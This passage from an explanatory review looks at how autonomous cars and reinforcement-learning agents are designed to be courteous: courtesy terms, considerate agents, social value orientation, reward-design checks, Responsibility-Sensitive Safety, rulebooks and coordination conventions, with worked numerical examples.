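| Baseline | Her cost in the baseline | Car's total cost if it goes first | Car's total cost if it yields | Result |
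|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent car | 0 | 2λ | 1 | Yields if λ is above 0.5 |
| Helpful car | 0 | 2λ | 1 | Yields if λ is above 0.5 |
| Carry on | 2 | 0 | 1 | Goes first at every λ |

Under the carry-on baseline she would have had to wait anyway, so the car does her no harm by going first, and the courtesy term is zero however large λ is. Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in simulation, where the car went first under the carry-on baseline and slowed down for the human under the other two.

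The result is even less courteous in the merge from the first section. For car 2, carrying on means holding its speed, and the merging driver then loses 5. Under the carry-on baseline, car 2 will therefore never open a gap, however high its designers set λ. Under the other two baselines it yields when λ is above 0.4, the same threshold as for the simple weight *w*.

With the helpful-car baseline, λ and *w* always have the same effect. No plan can leave the driver better off than a car devoted to helping her would, so the floor at zero never applies, and subtracting the baseline takes the same amount off every plan. In *Efficient Game-Theoretic Planning with Prediction Heuristic for Socially-Compliant Autonomous Driving*, Li, Trinh and colleagues (2022) drop the baseline and define courtesy as the other driver's reward. They give the car's own reward a weight of γ and the other driver's a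 weight of 1 − γ, which is equivalent to a λ of (1 − γ)/γ.

Choosing a baseline means deciding whether other people are entitled to an empty road, the car's full assistance, or only what they would have had if the car had carried on. Sun and colleagues call the absent-car baseline very generous and suggest that the helpful-car baseline may be unfair to the car's passenger, whose needs also count. If the car going straight has right of way, the carry-on baseline gives it the same priority as the law. But this baseline also protects whatever the car was already doing, because the car recalculates it at every step from its latest action. Once the car has begun to push in, the baseline becomes a car that keeps pushing in. A designer who publishes only λ therefore omits a value judgement that may matter more.

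### What the courteous car did

In the simulated lane changes, a selfish car cut in closely and made the driver behind it brake. As the researchers raised λ, the car left a larger gap, until the driver no longer had to brake. When she started slightly faster, the courteous car slowed down and merged behind her instead. At an intersection, the selfish car turned left across an oncoming driver and forced her to brake, while the courteous one waited in the middle until she had passed. The simulated human did exactly what the car's model predicted, so these runs show what the formula implies but are weak evidence of how real drivers would respond.

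In one simulation, an obstacle blocked the car's lane on a two-way road. To get round it, the car had to enter the opposite lane, where a human driver was approaching. Another vehicle was following the car. The researchers used the helpful-car baseline and made the car courteous only to the human. With a high enough λ, the car behaved very oddly. It reversed to block the vehicle behind it, waited for the human to pass, and then went round the obstacle.

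Sun and colleagues concede that this may not be practical on a real road, though they think it could suit situations where people have priority over all other autonomous agents. The car was following its instructions. The helpful-car baseline counts failing to help as harm, so the rule that help earns no bonus did not restrain the car. The objective gave no weight to the following vehicle, so obstructing it carried no penalty. If the researchers had used the absent-car baseline, and the other vehicle had been going to pull out anyway, the car would have had no reason to reverse.

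They also examined whether people drive as if they had a courtesy term. They took 153 changes into the left lane from the NGSIM recordings of Interstate 80 in California and used 100 of them to learn two cost functions by IRL. Both had features for speed, comfort, progress towards the new lane and distance from other cars, and one also had a feature for courtesy. On the remaining 53 lane changes, the trajectories planned with courtesy were significantly closer to what the human drivers had done and left more room for the driver behind in the new lane.

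Testing on separate lane changes was important because an extra feature nearly always improves the fit to the training data. The result is reasonable evidence that drivers take account of the person behind them. It is weaker evidence of courtesy, since a driver who leaves room behind her also lowers her own chance of being hit. The study also did not produce a human λ that a designer could copy. When the researchers added the courtesy feature, the fitted weight on speed fell about a hundredfold and the weight on smooth acceleration rose by about as much, so the weights evidently depend heavily on which other features are in the model. Sun and colleagues call the trade-off between courtesy and selfishness difficult to set.

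### Leaving things in order for the next person

The courteous car looks one second ahead. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, study agents whose effects on others come later. Their example is a kitchen that several students share, in which an agent learns by reinforcement learning to prepare a meal before somebody else comes in to cook. The agent receives its own reward at every step. On the last step it also receives a reward that depends on the state in which it leaves the kitchen:

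reward on the last step = α₁ × own reward + γ × α₂ × *F*

The researchers call α₁ and α₂ *caring coefficients*. Here γ is the discount on later rewards, as in the first section, and *F* measures how well others can expect to do from then on. The agent may not know who is coming next or what they want, so it works with several possibilities and a probability for each. *F* comes in three versions:

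- the average of others' expected future reward, weighted by probability;
- the worst case, which is the lowest expected future reward among the possibilities;
- a no-worse-than-before version, which averages again but takes, for each possibility, the lower of its value now and its value when the agent started.

The no-worse-than-before version resembles the courtesy term, with the initial state as the baseline. Harm reduces the agent's reward and help adds nothing.

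The three versions produce different behaviour, all of it arguably considerate, in a small grid world where six agents want to play with the same doll. The agent that has the doll first must decide where to leave it. With the average version, it leaves the doll as close as possible to the majority. With the worst-case version, it minimises the distance for whoever is furthest away. With the no-worse-than-before version, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make one agent's walk longer.

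For the kitchen experiments, the researchers used the average version, with both coefficients set to 1. Each action reduces the agent's reward by 1. They compared this agent with one that had only its own reward and one based on an earlier method by Krakovna and colleagues, which protects the agent's own ability to do future tasks. The table gives the extra steps for the first cook and then for the next one. An infinity sign means the next cook could not finish, and a negative number means she saved steps.

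| Agent's reward | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 0, ∞ | 0, ∞ | 0, ∞ | 0, 0 |
| Based on Krakovna and colleagues | 1, 0 | 1, ∞ | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| Average of others' future reward | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

In the salad task, an agent that thinks only of itself leaves the fridge open and ruins the remaining food. The other two agents take one step to close it. In the peanut task, the next cook has an allergy, so the kitchen needs disinfecting (two steps) and not just cleaning (one step). The agent based on the earlier method has no allergy itself, so it only cleans. In the salt task, the same agent is tall and puts the salt on the top shelf, where the next cook takes longer to reach it. These examples are simple, but they make a good case for defining consideration by what other people need rather than by imagining oneself in their place.

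In the cookie task, the agent uses one step to turn on an oven it doesn't need, which saves the next cook two steps. Under the no-worse-than-before version, it would have left the oven off, because turning it on would have taken a step and brought no reward. That rule discourages meddling, but it also discourages favours that help others more than they burden the agent.

High caring coefficients also cause problems. In another grid world, agents need a key to enter a factory and make a box. When α₂ is zero, the first agent leaves with the only key. When α₂ is small and positive, the first agent returns the key, losing little itself and greatly benefiting the second agent. When α₂ is large, the first agent hauls extra materials to the factory for the second, and the two agents' average reward falls. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday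 Scenarios* (2025) records a similar concern about driving, from an expert who advised that automated cars should avoid yielding unnecessarily if it might confuse or unsettle their passengers.

A further experiment resembles the case of the reversing car. One agent owns a garden on the shortest path to the exit and loses 20 whenever somebody walks through it. With a coefficient of 1 for the owner, the acting agent walks round the garden. With a coefficient of 10, it also takes a loss of 50 to build a fence that forces a third agent onto the longer path, even though it weighs that agent's interests equally with its own. It builds the fence only at the higher coefficient because a trespass by the third agent then counts as a loss of 200 instead of 20.

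The formula can also give the agent a reason never to finish. The agent receives the reward for others' future only when it finishes, and that reward is negative if others will have to spend effort on their own tasks. Suppose that each step has a reward of −1, γ is 0.9, and the next cook's rewards will total −20. Finishing immediately gives the agent −1 − 0.9 × 20, or −19. Staying in the kitchen forever gives it −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 and so on, or −10 in total, so the agent stays and the next cook never gets in. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that the average version does not have this problem if every step has a negative reward, finishing is possible and the future is not discounted (γ = 1), because the total reward for staying forever is then negative infinity.

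The method is hard to apply to a merge because the other agents follow fixed policies and wait until the first agent has finished, whereas drivers react to one another continuously. The method also requires comparing different people's rewards. If one person's delay registers as 10 and another's equal delay as 1, the agent will put far more effort into helping the first. The caring coefficients could correct for this, but the researchers admit that suitable values may be hard to find. They also note that somebody could set the coefficients so that the agent deliberately harms others. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues later presented the approach as a way for an agent to respect people whose values differ, in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024).

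### An angle chosen by hand

Designers can also take the social value orientation formula and choose the angle themselves. Crosato, Wei and colleagues did this in *Human-centric Autonomous Driving in an AV-Pedestrian Interactive Environment Using SVO* for a car that meets a single pedestrian on a straight road. They used reinforcement learning to train nine policies, with angles from 0° to 80°. The car's own reward was +30 for reaching a point 30 metres ahead, −30 for hitting the pedestrian, and an amount at each step that increased with its speed. The pedestrian's reward was his walking speed, but it counted only while he was crossing in front of the car.

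Each policy then drove through the same 100 simulated encounters, and none hit the pedestrian. The car generally took longer and kept further away as the angle increased, but the change was far from smooth. Below about 30° the angle made little difference, because the car took priority before the pedestrian could start to cross. At 50° both hesitated and sometimes reached an impasse. Above 60° the average time fell again, and at 80° the car stopped almost as soon as it saw the pedestrian. A designer who picked 50° as a sensible compromise would have got a car that was confusing to meet, and only testing would have revealed this.

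The reward formula also has a flaw. It counts the collision penalty as part of the car's own reward, which it multiplies by cos(φ). The penalty for hitting the pedestrian is therefore 30 at an angle of 0°, 15 at 60° and only about 5 at 80°, so the most altruistic car has the smallest penalty for running somebody over. The flaw did no damage here, probably because a car that stops early is seldom in a position to hit anyone, but designers can't rely on that.

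Li and colleagues handle safety differently: their planner rejects actions that would lead to a crash, then weighs courtesy against self-interest among the rest. In a simulated roundabout, their courteous car gave way to an egoistic one even though the model had assigned the courteous car the role of leader. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (Crosato, Shum and colleagues, 2023) combined SVO with reinforcement learning and a new pedestrian model. The resulting policies produced different driving styles, and some cars stopped short to help a pedestrian cross.

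### When hand-set numbers go wrong

Mistakes like the flaw in the pedestrian reward make people distrust hand-written objectives. Knox and colleagues, whose comparison of crashing with staying parked appeared in the first section, devised eight checks for finding such mistakes.

| Check | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a way of driving instead of for its results |
| Preference order | A worse trip that scores above one that people agree is better |
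| Risk tolerance | A crash rate that people would not accept |
| Loopholes | Bad behaviour that earns reward, such as circling to collect points for progress |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but have no term |
| Redundant attributes | One outcome that counts in several terms |
| Trial and error | Weights that designers adjusted until the trained car drove acceptably |
| Incomplete description | Unpublished details, such as when a trip ends |

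A reward function that fails any of the first five has a fault, while failing one of the others is only a warning. Of the 19 publications the researchers surveyed, 13 clearly rewarded ways of driving. One penalised every lane change, which discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. All eight teams that described how they designed their rewards had used trial and error.

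The risk tolerance check can be worked through for a car crossing an intersection. Its designers gave it −0.01 for every fifth of a second, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues estimate that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds and scores 0.8. A trip that ends in a crash halfway scores −10.1, and standing still until the 20-second limit scores −1. Let *p* be the share of trips that succeed. Driving and standing still are equally good when

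0.8*p* − 10.1(1 − *p*) = −1

This gives *p* = 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835. The reward function therefore favours driving even if the car crashes on nearly one trip in six. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so the car would crash once every 0.11 kilometres.

A larger penalty would fix this in principle. The collision penalty in the same reward function would have to rise from 10 to about 9 million to require 100,000 kilometres between crashes. But a car that is still learning crashes often, and with a penalty that large it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves.

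These results show that designers can't judge a weight by looking at it. A penalty of 10 may sound severe next to a reward of 1 without being so, and whether a λ of 0.5 is moderate depends on which delays it would impose on whom. The results don't show that learning the reward from people would be safer. Knox and colleagues point out that nobody can tell whether a learned reward function is right without already knowing what the right one is, and that nearly all of their checks apply to learned reward functions as well.

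Expressing everything in money would make the weights easier to judge. Knox and colleagues propose an objective that adds up the gains and losses of everyone affected, and they note that the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. But the proposal depends on what people would pay to avoid a loss, and richer people can pay more. If a designer used those sums without adjusting them, the car would give way more readily to richer people.

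### Reward design since then

Recent work still relies on hand-set weights. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) finds that designers typically build a reward by adding up several terms, each with its own weight. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists many such terms, including penalties for braking and jerky steering that are meant to improve comfort. In *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026), each vehicle's reward has terms for staying close to 15 metres per second, for a comfortable ride and for avoiding collisions, but nothing in it reflects the discomfort of people in another vehicle that has to brake for it.

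When designers put a number on harm to others, the number can be surprising. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) assigns −10 to a collision with a vehicle, −15 to a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist, −15 to leaving the road and +25 to a successful trip. By these figures, hitting a cyclist is as bad as driving off the road. If staying parked scores zero and only these rewards count, a car that hits a pedestrian on 60 per cent of its trips and completes the rest still scores better on average than a parked one. Safe reinforcement learning usually limits risk in other ways too, so the trained car need not drive like that. An advantage of writing the numbers down is that anyone can work out what they imply.

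Designers may also let passengers make part of the choice. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026), the reward function depends on whether the passenger asks for fast driving, comfortable driving or an emergency stop. A large penalty for collisions is meant to outweigh everything else in fast mode, and the car must still respect traffic signals and pedestrian crossings. Within those limits, the passenger, but not the people around the car, decides how much it should hurry.

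Designers of robots that move among pedestrians are more used to specifying consideration themselves. Every study covered by *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025) penalises the robot for collisions and for coming uncomfortably close to people. Some also penalise it for intruding on a group or splitting one up. These rules are simpler than a courtesy term because they need no model of what each person wants, but they will miss any inconvenience that doesn't involve distance.

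The 2025 survey of motion planning warns that too many reward terms make the weights harder to tune, give the learner conflicting aims and obscure the main task. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) found that a common learning algorithm failed to optimise a popular reward with many terms when trained on larger batches of experience, which is one way to scale up training. They replaced that reward with a single quantity, the share of the route that the car completes. An infraction either ends the drive or multiplies that share by a fraction. For example, if a car finishes 80 per cent of its route and an infraction halves its score, it gets 0.4. With this reward, their car scored 64 on a benchmark in the CARLA driving simulator, well ahead of reinforcement learning methods with more complicated rewards.

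This is a serious objection to adding a courtesy term to a long list of others. It applies less to Sun and colleagues' car, which recomputes its plan at each step and does not have to learn from the reward. A designer could also follow Jaeger and colleagues and treat forcing another driver to brake hard as an infraction, although somebody would still have to decide how hard is too hard and how large the fraction should be. A car can also complete its route without infractions while inconveniencing everyone around it, so a high score for doing so is not evidence that it is considerate. *Evaluating Scenario-based Decision-making for Interactive Autonomous Driving Using Rational Criteria* (2025) includes "unselfishness" among its criteria for judging a car's decisions, but assesses it largely by how well the car predicts other drivers' intentions and adjusts to them, which a selfish car would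 also need to do.

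## The view that rules and shared conventions matter more than weights

The approaches described so far each produce a number, either an angle that a program estimates from human driving or a weight that designers put on other people's rewards. Other researchers think such a number misses most of good driving, which in their view consists of fulfilling duties and doing what others can reasonably expect. A driver who stops at a red light on an empty road at three in the morning does so because she has a duty to stop, not because she is weighing anybody's losses. A driver who stops at a green light to wave somebody across may be kinder than average, but she confuses the drivers behind her, who expect her to go.

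### Reasonable care as a distance

Legislators and courts have written down some of these duties, and engineers have tried to express them mathematically. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a widely discussed version called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology, and wanted a safety promise that a manufacturer could keep. No manufacturer can promise that its car will never be in an accident. On a multi-lane highway, a car surrounded by others can't escape if one swerves into it, and it can avoid such situations only by staying parked. The researchers put the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours of driving and thought the public would want machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that through test driving would take about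 30 billion miles, and the tests would have to be repeated after every change to the planning software.

They therefore promise something narrower, which is that the car will never cause an accident. To decide who causes one, they borrow the duty of care from tort law, the part of the law that deals with harm to others. It requires people to take reasonable care when they do something that could hurt somebody, and courts work out case by case what is reasonable. RSS fixes one interpretation in advance, with five rules:

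1. Don't run into the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Wait for others to give you the right of way, and never take it.
4. Be careful where you can't see far.
5. If you can avoid an accident without causing another, do so.

Each rule then becomes a formula. For the first, the car must keep a distance from which it could still stop if the driver in front braked hard:

safe distance = *v*ᵣρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*ᵣ + *a*ρ)² / 2*b*ᵣ − *v*f² / 2*b*f

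Here *v*ᵣ and *v*f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the rear car might accelerate at *a* until it responds, that it then brakes at *b*ᵣ or harder, and that the front car never brakes harder than *b*f. Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is 1 second, *a* is 2 m/s², *b*ᵣ is 4 m/s² and *b*f is 8 m/s². The rear car covers 21 metres before it responds, then another 60.5 metres as it brakes from 22 metres per second. The front car stops in 25 metres. The safe distance is therefore 21 + 60.5 − 25, or 56.5 metres.

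If the gap falls below this distance, the rear car must start braking within its response time and keep braking until it has stopped or the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that does this never hits the car in front, provided that the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than assumed. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves that RSS prevents collisions along the lane, using KeYmaera X, a program for proving theorems about moving systems. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also argue that if all road users followed the rules, there would be no accidents.

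The required distance depends on the assumed numbers. If the rear car had to allow for the front car stopping dead, it would need 81.5 metres. If the rear car could respond in 0.2 seconds, about 31 metres would be enough. The common advice to stay two seconds behind gives 40 metres at this speed. A larger distance protects the people in both cars, but it takes up road and makes merging harder. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognise this trade-off and want regulators to set the numbers. Under RSS somebody still has to weigh safety against delay, but a public body would do it once for every car, which is arguably better than letting each manufacturer choose its own λ.

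### Ranking rules instead of adding weights

A self-driving car has to follow many rules besides those about collisions, and sometimes it can't follow them all. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, handle this by ranking the rules. Each rule in their *rulebook* has a measure of how badly a course of events breaks it. For a speed limit, this might be the number of seconds the car spends above it, and for a rule against hurting people, it might be the energy that a crash transfers to their bodies.

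With a full ranking, the car compares two trajectories by the highest-ranked rule on which they differ. Suppose it can't stop before an obstacle but can avoid it by crossing a double line. Avoiding collisions ranks above keeping to the line, so the car crosses. A weighted sum could give the same result, but only with the right weights. With a ranking, no gain in speed or comfort can make up for even a slightly worse collision, whereas progress could make up for a crash under most of the objectives that Knox and colleagues examined.

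A strict ranking can also lead to choices that many people would reject. In one simulated test, the car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second when two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane. It could not stop in time. When all collisions counted the same, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because swerving gave it more room to brake. When the rule against at-fault collisions ranked above the rule against collisions that others cause, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way, which meant a harder crash for the people in both vehicles. Censi and colleagues present this ranking as a way to account for liability, and they say it captures the idea behind RSS.

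Courtesy is difficult to rank. In the merge, car 2 loses two units if it yields, and car 1 loses five if car 2 holds. If "don't delay others" ranks above "keep moving", car 2 yields, but it would also give up two units to save another driver a tenth of a unit. If "don't delay others" ranks lower, car 2 never yields. A designer who wants it to yield for five units but not for a tenth has to trade one loss against the other. Rulebooks allow this by letting designers combine rules of equal rank into a weighted sum, which again requires choosing *w*.

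According to Censi and colleagues, nuTonomy's software had about 15 rules. They estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals, arranged in about a dozen priority groups. They put human safety first but consider the order of the other groups open to discussion, and they want public debate and regulation to settle the priorities that concern safety and liability. They also suggest that a car could learn from local drivers how much space to leave when it passes an obstacle. Higher-priority safety rules would limit the damage if it learned something foolish.

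### Who has to brake

A rule against collisions doesn't specify how much each driver must do to avoid one. Drivers have more responsibility for the car in front of them than for the car behind, and on a ramp the division is less clear. Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, try to learn the division of responsibility from human driving.

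They start from a *control barrier function*, a number *h* that is positive while the cars are safe and reaches zero at the edge of danger. The cars may let *h* fall quickly while it is large, but they must not let it fall at all once it reaches zero. How one car must drive to meet this condition depends on what the other does. A car that prepares for the worst possible behaviour from everyone else is safe, but it drives too cautiously for ordinary traffic and sometimes can't find any acceptable plan.

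Cosner and colleagues instead give each of the two cars half of the necessary correction and then move part of it from one to the other. If the cars must contribute 4 units together, an equal division gives each 2. If the rear car has more responsibility, its share might rise to 3 and the front car's fall to 1. The adjustments cannot add up to less than zero, because the two shares would then fall short of 4. The adjustment can differ between situations, and a learning algorithm searches for values consistent with what drivers did in the recordings.

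The cars stay safe if each does its share, but a human driver doesn't know her share and may not do it. The estimates also have a weakness in common with inverse reinforcement learning. Cosner and colleagues point out that the data don't show whether a driver acted as he did because he wanted to or because he had to. Somebody who brakes early for comfort will seem to have accepted extra responsibility. The problem gets worse if designers treat the learned shares as duties. Cyclists often get out of a car's way because they are more likely to be hurt in a crash, and a method that learns from behavior could record this as the cyclist's responsibility.

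### When the rules permit either choice

None of these methods specifies whether car 2 should open a gap. Under RSS, car 1 must not cut in recklessly or take the right of way, but car 2 may either yield or hold its speed. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) uses a logic of obligations and permissions to restate RSS as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively. If every driver made full use of that permission and never let anyone in, the promise of zero accidents would still hold, but the merging car could wait at the end of the ramp indefinitely.

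Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues don't want this outcome. They say RSS should produce an agile car, and they reject as over-cautious the idea that a car may change lanes only if it disturbs no one else. This specifies how much car 1 may impose on car 2, but not how much car 2 should offer.

A supporter of weights can accept all of this by using the rules to exclude dangerous actions and *w* to choose among the rest. Li and colleagues' planner already works this way. Unwritten conventions are a harder challenge for weights, because in some situations no amount of concern for the other driver determines what to do.

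### Two drivers at a crossing

Drivers A and B reach an unmarked crossing at the same moment. If one goes and the other waits, the one who goes loses nothing and the one who waits loses 2. If both wait, each loses 3. If both go, they crash and each loses 100.

| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | A loses 100, B loses 100 | A loses 0, B loses 2 |
| **A waits** | A loses 2, B loses 0 | A loses 3, B loses 3 |

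If drivers A and B are both selfish, each should go if the other waits and wait if the other goes. There are therefore two Nash equilibria, one with A first and one with B first. To check whether more considerate drivers would coordinate more easily, the next table gives A's loss at three social value orientations, when A weighs its own loss by the cosine of the angle and B's by the sine.

| A's angle | B goes: A's loss from going | B goes: A's loss from waiting | B waits: A's loss from going | B waits: A's loss from waiting |
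|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 45° | 141 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| 90° | 100 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

At every angle, A should wait if B goes and go if B waits, so the same two equilibria remain. The angle changes only which of them A prefers. At 0° A would like to go first, at 90° A would like B to go first, and at 45° A doesn't mind. Two selfish drivers both want to go first and two altruistic drivers both want to go second, so in neither case do their preferences settle who goes first.

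If neither driver can tell what the other will do, they may have to choose at random. For each angle, there is a probability of going that neither driver would gain by changing. It is about 3 per cent for two selfish drivers and 1 per cent for two altruistic ones, so greater concern for the other driver makes crashes less likely but standoffs more likely. Selfish drivers both wait in about 94 per cent of attempts and crash in roughly one in 1,100, while altruistic drivers both wait in about 98 per cent and crash in roughly one in 10,000.

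Concern does help if the drivers' situations differ and both of them know it. Suppose that B is in a hurry, and loses 4 by waiting for A and 5 if both wait. Two drivers at 45° will both prefer that B go first, while two selfish drivers will still disagree. But A usually can't see that B is in a hurry. With a convention, such as giving way to the driver on the right, neither driver needs to know the other's situation. Having the same convention as everyone else matters much more than which convention it is.

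### When both drivers think they lead

Some planners avoid the problem by naming one car the leader, but cars on the road have no assigned leader. Geary and Gouk (2020), in *Altruistic Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving with Sparse Rewards*, examine what happens when each car assigns the roles for itself. In their example, one car must change lanes to avoid a stopped vehicle, and another car occupies the lane it needs. The cars crash if both are selfish and assume they lead, but if both are completely altruistic, each makes way for the other and neither achieves its goal.

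The *Area of Conflict* is the share of all possible pairs of weights that produce such a clash. Under SVO it is one half in this example, because both cars push ahead if both angles are below 45° and both hold back if both are above. In simulations with 25 combinations of weights, SVO produced conflicts in 13.

Their remedy is for each driver to take into account that the other is considerate too. Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the drivers' own rewards and α₁ and α₂ their degrees of altruism, from 0 to 1. Driver 1 then maximises

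[(1 − α₁)*r*₁ + α₁(1 − α₂)*r*₂] / (1 − α₁α₂)

and driver 2 does the same with the numbers exchanged. Suppose that α₁ is 0.8 and α₂ is 0.6. If each driver simply gave the other's reward a weight of α and their own a weight of 1 − α, both would give way. Under the new formula, driver 1's own reward has a weight of 0.2 in the numerator and driver 2's has 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.32, so driver 1 gives way. Driver 2's own reward has a weight of 0.4 and driver 1's only 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.12, so driver 2 goes. The Area of Conflict falls to about 39 per cent, and the simulations had conflicts in 9 combinations instead of 13.

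This total includes more conflicts in which both drivers push ahead, at 39 per cent of pairs compared with 25 per cent under SVO. With equal stakes, as in their example, the new formula never makes both drivers wait, so every remaining conflict is of this kind. Two drivers with an α of 0.6 would previously have waited for each other, but now both go because each reckons that the other is content to wait. In the crossing example, each driver loses 100 in a crash and 3 in a standoff, so replacing standoffs with crashes would leave drivers worse off. The method also assumes that each driver knows the other's α.

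Geary, Ramamoorthy and Gouk (2020), in *Resolving Conflict in Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, measured the effect of such conflicts in a similar simulated lane change with a limit of 10 seconds. When the cars agreed on who went first, they finished in 4.9 or 6.3 seconds on average, depending on the order. They almost never finished safely when both tried to go first, and they never finished when both gave way.

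They also studied 11 people who drove a simulated car with a keyboard. Before each of four lane changes, the researchers told them that the autonomous car would be more aggressive, less aggressive, more passive or less passive than they had been. The car actually used the same passive program every time. People who expected it to be more aggressive or less passive than they were merged behind it, and the others merged ahead. Geary and colleagues take this as support for their formula, since a model with only the driver's own weight predicts no change. But a purely selfish driver would also wait if she expected the other car to go. The experiment is better evidence for the simpler claim that expectations decide who goes first, though 11 people making four lane changes each can't establish it firmly.

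### Standoffs between driverless taxis

Driverless taxis now sometimes get stuck when they meet on public roads. Miami New Times' *Waymo standoff blocks Miami Beach intersection* describes a 21-second video that circulated in 2026. Two Waymo robotaxis sit stopped at an intersection while traffic builds up, until one turns right and onlookers cheer. World Journal's *誰會讓路？* ("Who will give way?") describes a video from Austin of cars from three companies on a narrow street between parked vehicles. A Tesla was stuck behind a parked car, while a Waymo met a Zoox coming the other way. The Zoox backed up until it ran out of room, and the Waymo kept moving towards it although there seemed to be space to pass. The video ends before the cars get free.

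Videos like these show that standoffs happen, but not how often or why. One commenter on the Austin video guessed that the Waymo had mistaken the front of the Zoox for its back and thought it was following it, which would be an error of perception rather than a lack of courtesy. In December 2025, three Waymos blocked a dead-end street in San Francisco until an employee arrived, but according to Jalopnik's *Waymo Three Way Is Not As Thrilling At It Sounds*, two of them had frozen after touching each other. The Miami Beach case looks most like the crossing example. Cars from one company presumably run much the same software, so two of them in a symmetrical situation will tend to make the same choice, which is always a mistake at a crossing.

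### Conventions from a crossing game

Yang, Liu and colleagues tried to extract unwritten conventions from people's behaviour and teach them to machines in their July 2026 preprint, *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*. They recruited 96 adults for a computer game in which one player controlled a pedestrian and another a vehicle on crossing paths. Players could only speed up, slow down or keep their speed. Each player began with 50 points and lost some while changing speed. The first to cross gained 50. After a collision, the vehicle player's score was −100 and the pedestrian's −150. The researchers changed the pairings from trial to trial and didn't tell players who their partners were. They collected 3,456 games between humans, each lasting about six seconds.

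They then sorted the games by the two players' combined score, looked for differences between the high-scoring and low-scoring games, and found three principles.

- **Predictable outcome.** In the best games it soon became clear who would cross first. A neural network estimated the probability of each outcome (pedestrian first, vehicle first or collision), and the researchers calculated the entropy of the estimate. A forecast of 90, 5 and 5 per cent has an entropy of about 0.57 bits, and an even three-way split has about 1.58. Entropy fell quickly in the best games and stayed high until late in the games that ended in a collision.
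- **Complementary orientations.** The researchers computed an SVO angle for each player at every moment. In the best games the two angles soon added up to about 90°, with one player claiming priority and the other yielding. The sum was lower when both raced ahead and higher when both held back.
- **Awareness of advantage.** The player who started closer or faster usually went first. From equal positions, the vehicle tended to go first.

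Yang and colleagues tested five small, fast language models on 6,924 moments from these games. Each model controlled one player for two seconds while the other player repeated the recorded movements. When the models had only a description of the game, three made a collision more likely than the human players had, without being more likely to cross first. A fourth was more likely to cross first but also took more risk, and the fifth, GPT-5.4-Mini, was safer but gave way too readily. After the researchers added the three principles to the instructions, no model was riskier than the human players, and only GPT-5.4-Mini still crossed first less often than they did.

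Language models respond too slowly to play live, so the researchers trained small networks to copy one model's decisions and paired them with 24 new people. Pairs that included the network with the three principles scored nearly four times as much as pairs with the network that had only the game's description. They also scored 43 per cent more than the human pairs in the original experiment. The human partners' own average score was also higher with this network (68) than with any other.

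The fourfold improvement is partly due to a weak baseline. A third network copied a model that was told only to prioritise avoiding a collision over crossing first, and the three principles raised the combined score by just 12 per cent over that instruction.

The researchers also trained networks to imitate the human games, and none matched the one with the three principles. In matches between networks, the one trained on only the best games did worse than those trained on a wider range, apparently because it never learned to recover from a bad start. Yang and colleagues conclude that imitation can't recover the logic of coordination. However, they got the three principles from the same recordings, by comparing good games with bad ones. Their result counts against copying people's movements, but it doesn't show that human behaviour is a poor source of conventions.

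When each network played against a copy of itself, those without the principle about advantage scored consistently lower. Identical players need some difference between their situations to decide who goes first, and this principle specifies which difference to use.

### From the keyboard to the road

Unlike people on a real street, players in the game couldn't steer, make eye contact or get hurt. The stakes were also unrealistic. If one ignores the penalty for changing speed, a vehicle player who pushes ahead gets 100 points if the pedestrian yields and −100 if they collide, while yielding gives 50. Pushing ahead is the better choice as long as the risk of a collision is below 25 per cent. A sensible driver would not accept such a risk, so conventions that work in the game may be too risky for a real road. The researchers also paid participants according to their final ranking, so a player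 could benefit from somebody else's low score.

The principle about orientations is less about values than its name suggests, because the researchers calculate the angles from how far and how fast the players have moved. In their formula, the angles add up to 90° when one player's speed is as far above the human average as the other's is below it, after an adjustment for the two roles. They also add up to 90° when both players keep to the average speed, even if the players are about to collide. The sum describes how the players are sharing the road at that moment, and it can equal 90° without either player caring about the other.

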